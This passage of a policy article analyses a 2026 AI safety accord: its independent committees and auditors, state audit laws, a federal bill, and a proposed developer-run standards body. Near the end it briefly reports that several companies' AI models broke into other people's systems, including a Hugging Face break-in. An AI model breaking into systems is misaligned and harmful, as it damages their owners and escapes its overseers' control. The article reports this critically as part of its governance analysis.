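**Meta** has already had to adopt a similar arrangement. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on the company, then called Facebook, for privacy violations and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee selects the members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter and may not rely mainly on what management says. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

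That order settles most of what the accord leaves open, and it applies to a company whose chief executive controls the shareholder vote. It did not guarantee good results, and in 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. But the FTC learned of these problems and could act on them, whereas the accord does not require anyone to disclose an auditor's bad report outside the company.

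Nvidia is the only signatory where no founder, parent organisation or special class of shares controls board elections. At the other five, whoever holds that control could replace a director who resisted a launch. Nvidia's committee may therefore be the most secure, but Nvidia mainly sells chips to other developers.

### State laws and a bill in Congress

The accord's only line on legislation is that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law. Illinois has already legislated on one layer with SB 315, which requires annual independent safety audits from 2028. Auditors hired under the accord will therefore work without that legal requirement throughout 2027.

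Illinois's annual audit requirement will matter most after an auditor criticises a developer. Under the accord, the developer could end the auditor's contract and take months to find a replacement, but in Illinois it would still have to be audited the following year. An annual requirement alone does not prevent a company from switching to a more lenient auditor, so the law also has to control who may do the audits.

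California has begun to deal with that problem. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover the checking of AI systems and the people who audit them. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Directors without technical staff would benefit from both states' approaches, because they could rely on a vetted auditor whose work management could not simply cancel.

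The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Its prospects are uncertain. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

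A federal law could also weaken oversight. Congress has previously tried to override state AI laws. If it succeeded and copied the accord's wording into the new law, companies would be legally required to appoint an "independent" committee and auditor, but the word would remain undefined, and the Illinois audits might end.

The next federal document on the subject is likely to settle little, because its writers will have almost no evidence of how the committees and auditors perform. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, the day after the target date for the committees' meetings.

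Securities regulation could improve disclosure sooner. According to Crowell & Moring, the Investor Advisory Committee recommended in 2025 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Such a rule would cover Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, but probably not a developer that stayed private.

### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could supply some of the definitions missing from the accord. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI in July 2026 (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*,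 2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The developers first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. Officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from The Information's unnamed sources, as relayed in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

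The planned body's main tasks, according to 李, would be to support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some of those involved thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to keep up.

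SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. FINRA works because firms that deal with the public must generally belong to it and because the SEC supervises it. FINRA can expel a broker from the business. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes a plan for SAFA to go ahead "without government oversight". Unless a law or a large customer required membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave SAFA and carry on as before.

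Certifying auditors would be SAFA's most useful task and the one most open to abuse. US accountants largely policed themselves until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created a separate board, under the SEC, to inspect audit firms. SAFA would start with a more awkward arrangement, because the developers that hire the auditors would help decide which ones qualify. Public criteria and a certification panel that the developers could not dismiss would reduce this conflict of interest.

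The reported candidates for senior posts show how small the field is. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration, were possible leaders. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The companies had reportedly not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring rare expertise, but METR assesses OpenAI's models, so Barnes could end up advising on the certification of her own organisation.

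Meta and many open-source developers would be outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would become a barrier to competitors that had no part in writing them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions and warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

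The accord carries some of the same antitrust risk because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared method for testing models should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay them, because it doesn't directly limit what anyone can sell.

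The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive by early December. If it opens, there could be two sets of standards, one from SAFA's three founders and another from the accord's six signatories. An auditor who works for several developers would need to know which to apply.

### Self-policing or a first step

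Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do". He had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so his acceptance of outside audits and a board committee is a concession. He also called the commitments "a significant positive step", in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

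The National Law Review makes a stronger case for the approach. Detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, and developers know things about their models that regulators do not. Requiring controls, independent tests and board oversight partly avoids these problems. Once the companies have teams, auditors and committees, lawmakers can also write rules for them.

Audit committees developed in roughly this way, from voluntary practice to law, but the change took six decades and a series of scandals. The New York Stock Exchange recommended the committees around 1940 and required them from 1978. Enron had one when it collapsed, and Congress imposed today's strict rules only in 2002.

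Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives unsafe decisions can reduce the harms of AI. That overstates the case, because a good committee could prevent some harm without a law, but he is right about the main weakness of self-policing. Huang said after the signing that there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety, but a safety committee is needed mostly when the two do conflict.

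President Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, several of these companies reported that their models had broken into other people's systems. This is a poor record on which to ask for the public's trust, although it does not prove that the commitments were useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

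Liability may give the accord more force than its signatories intended. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts often judge whether a company was careless by what others in its industry consider normal precautions. The six signatories described their controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future", and plaintiffs can quote those words against a company that never hired its auditor if its model causes harm in 2027.
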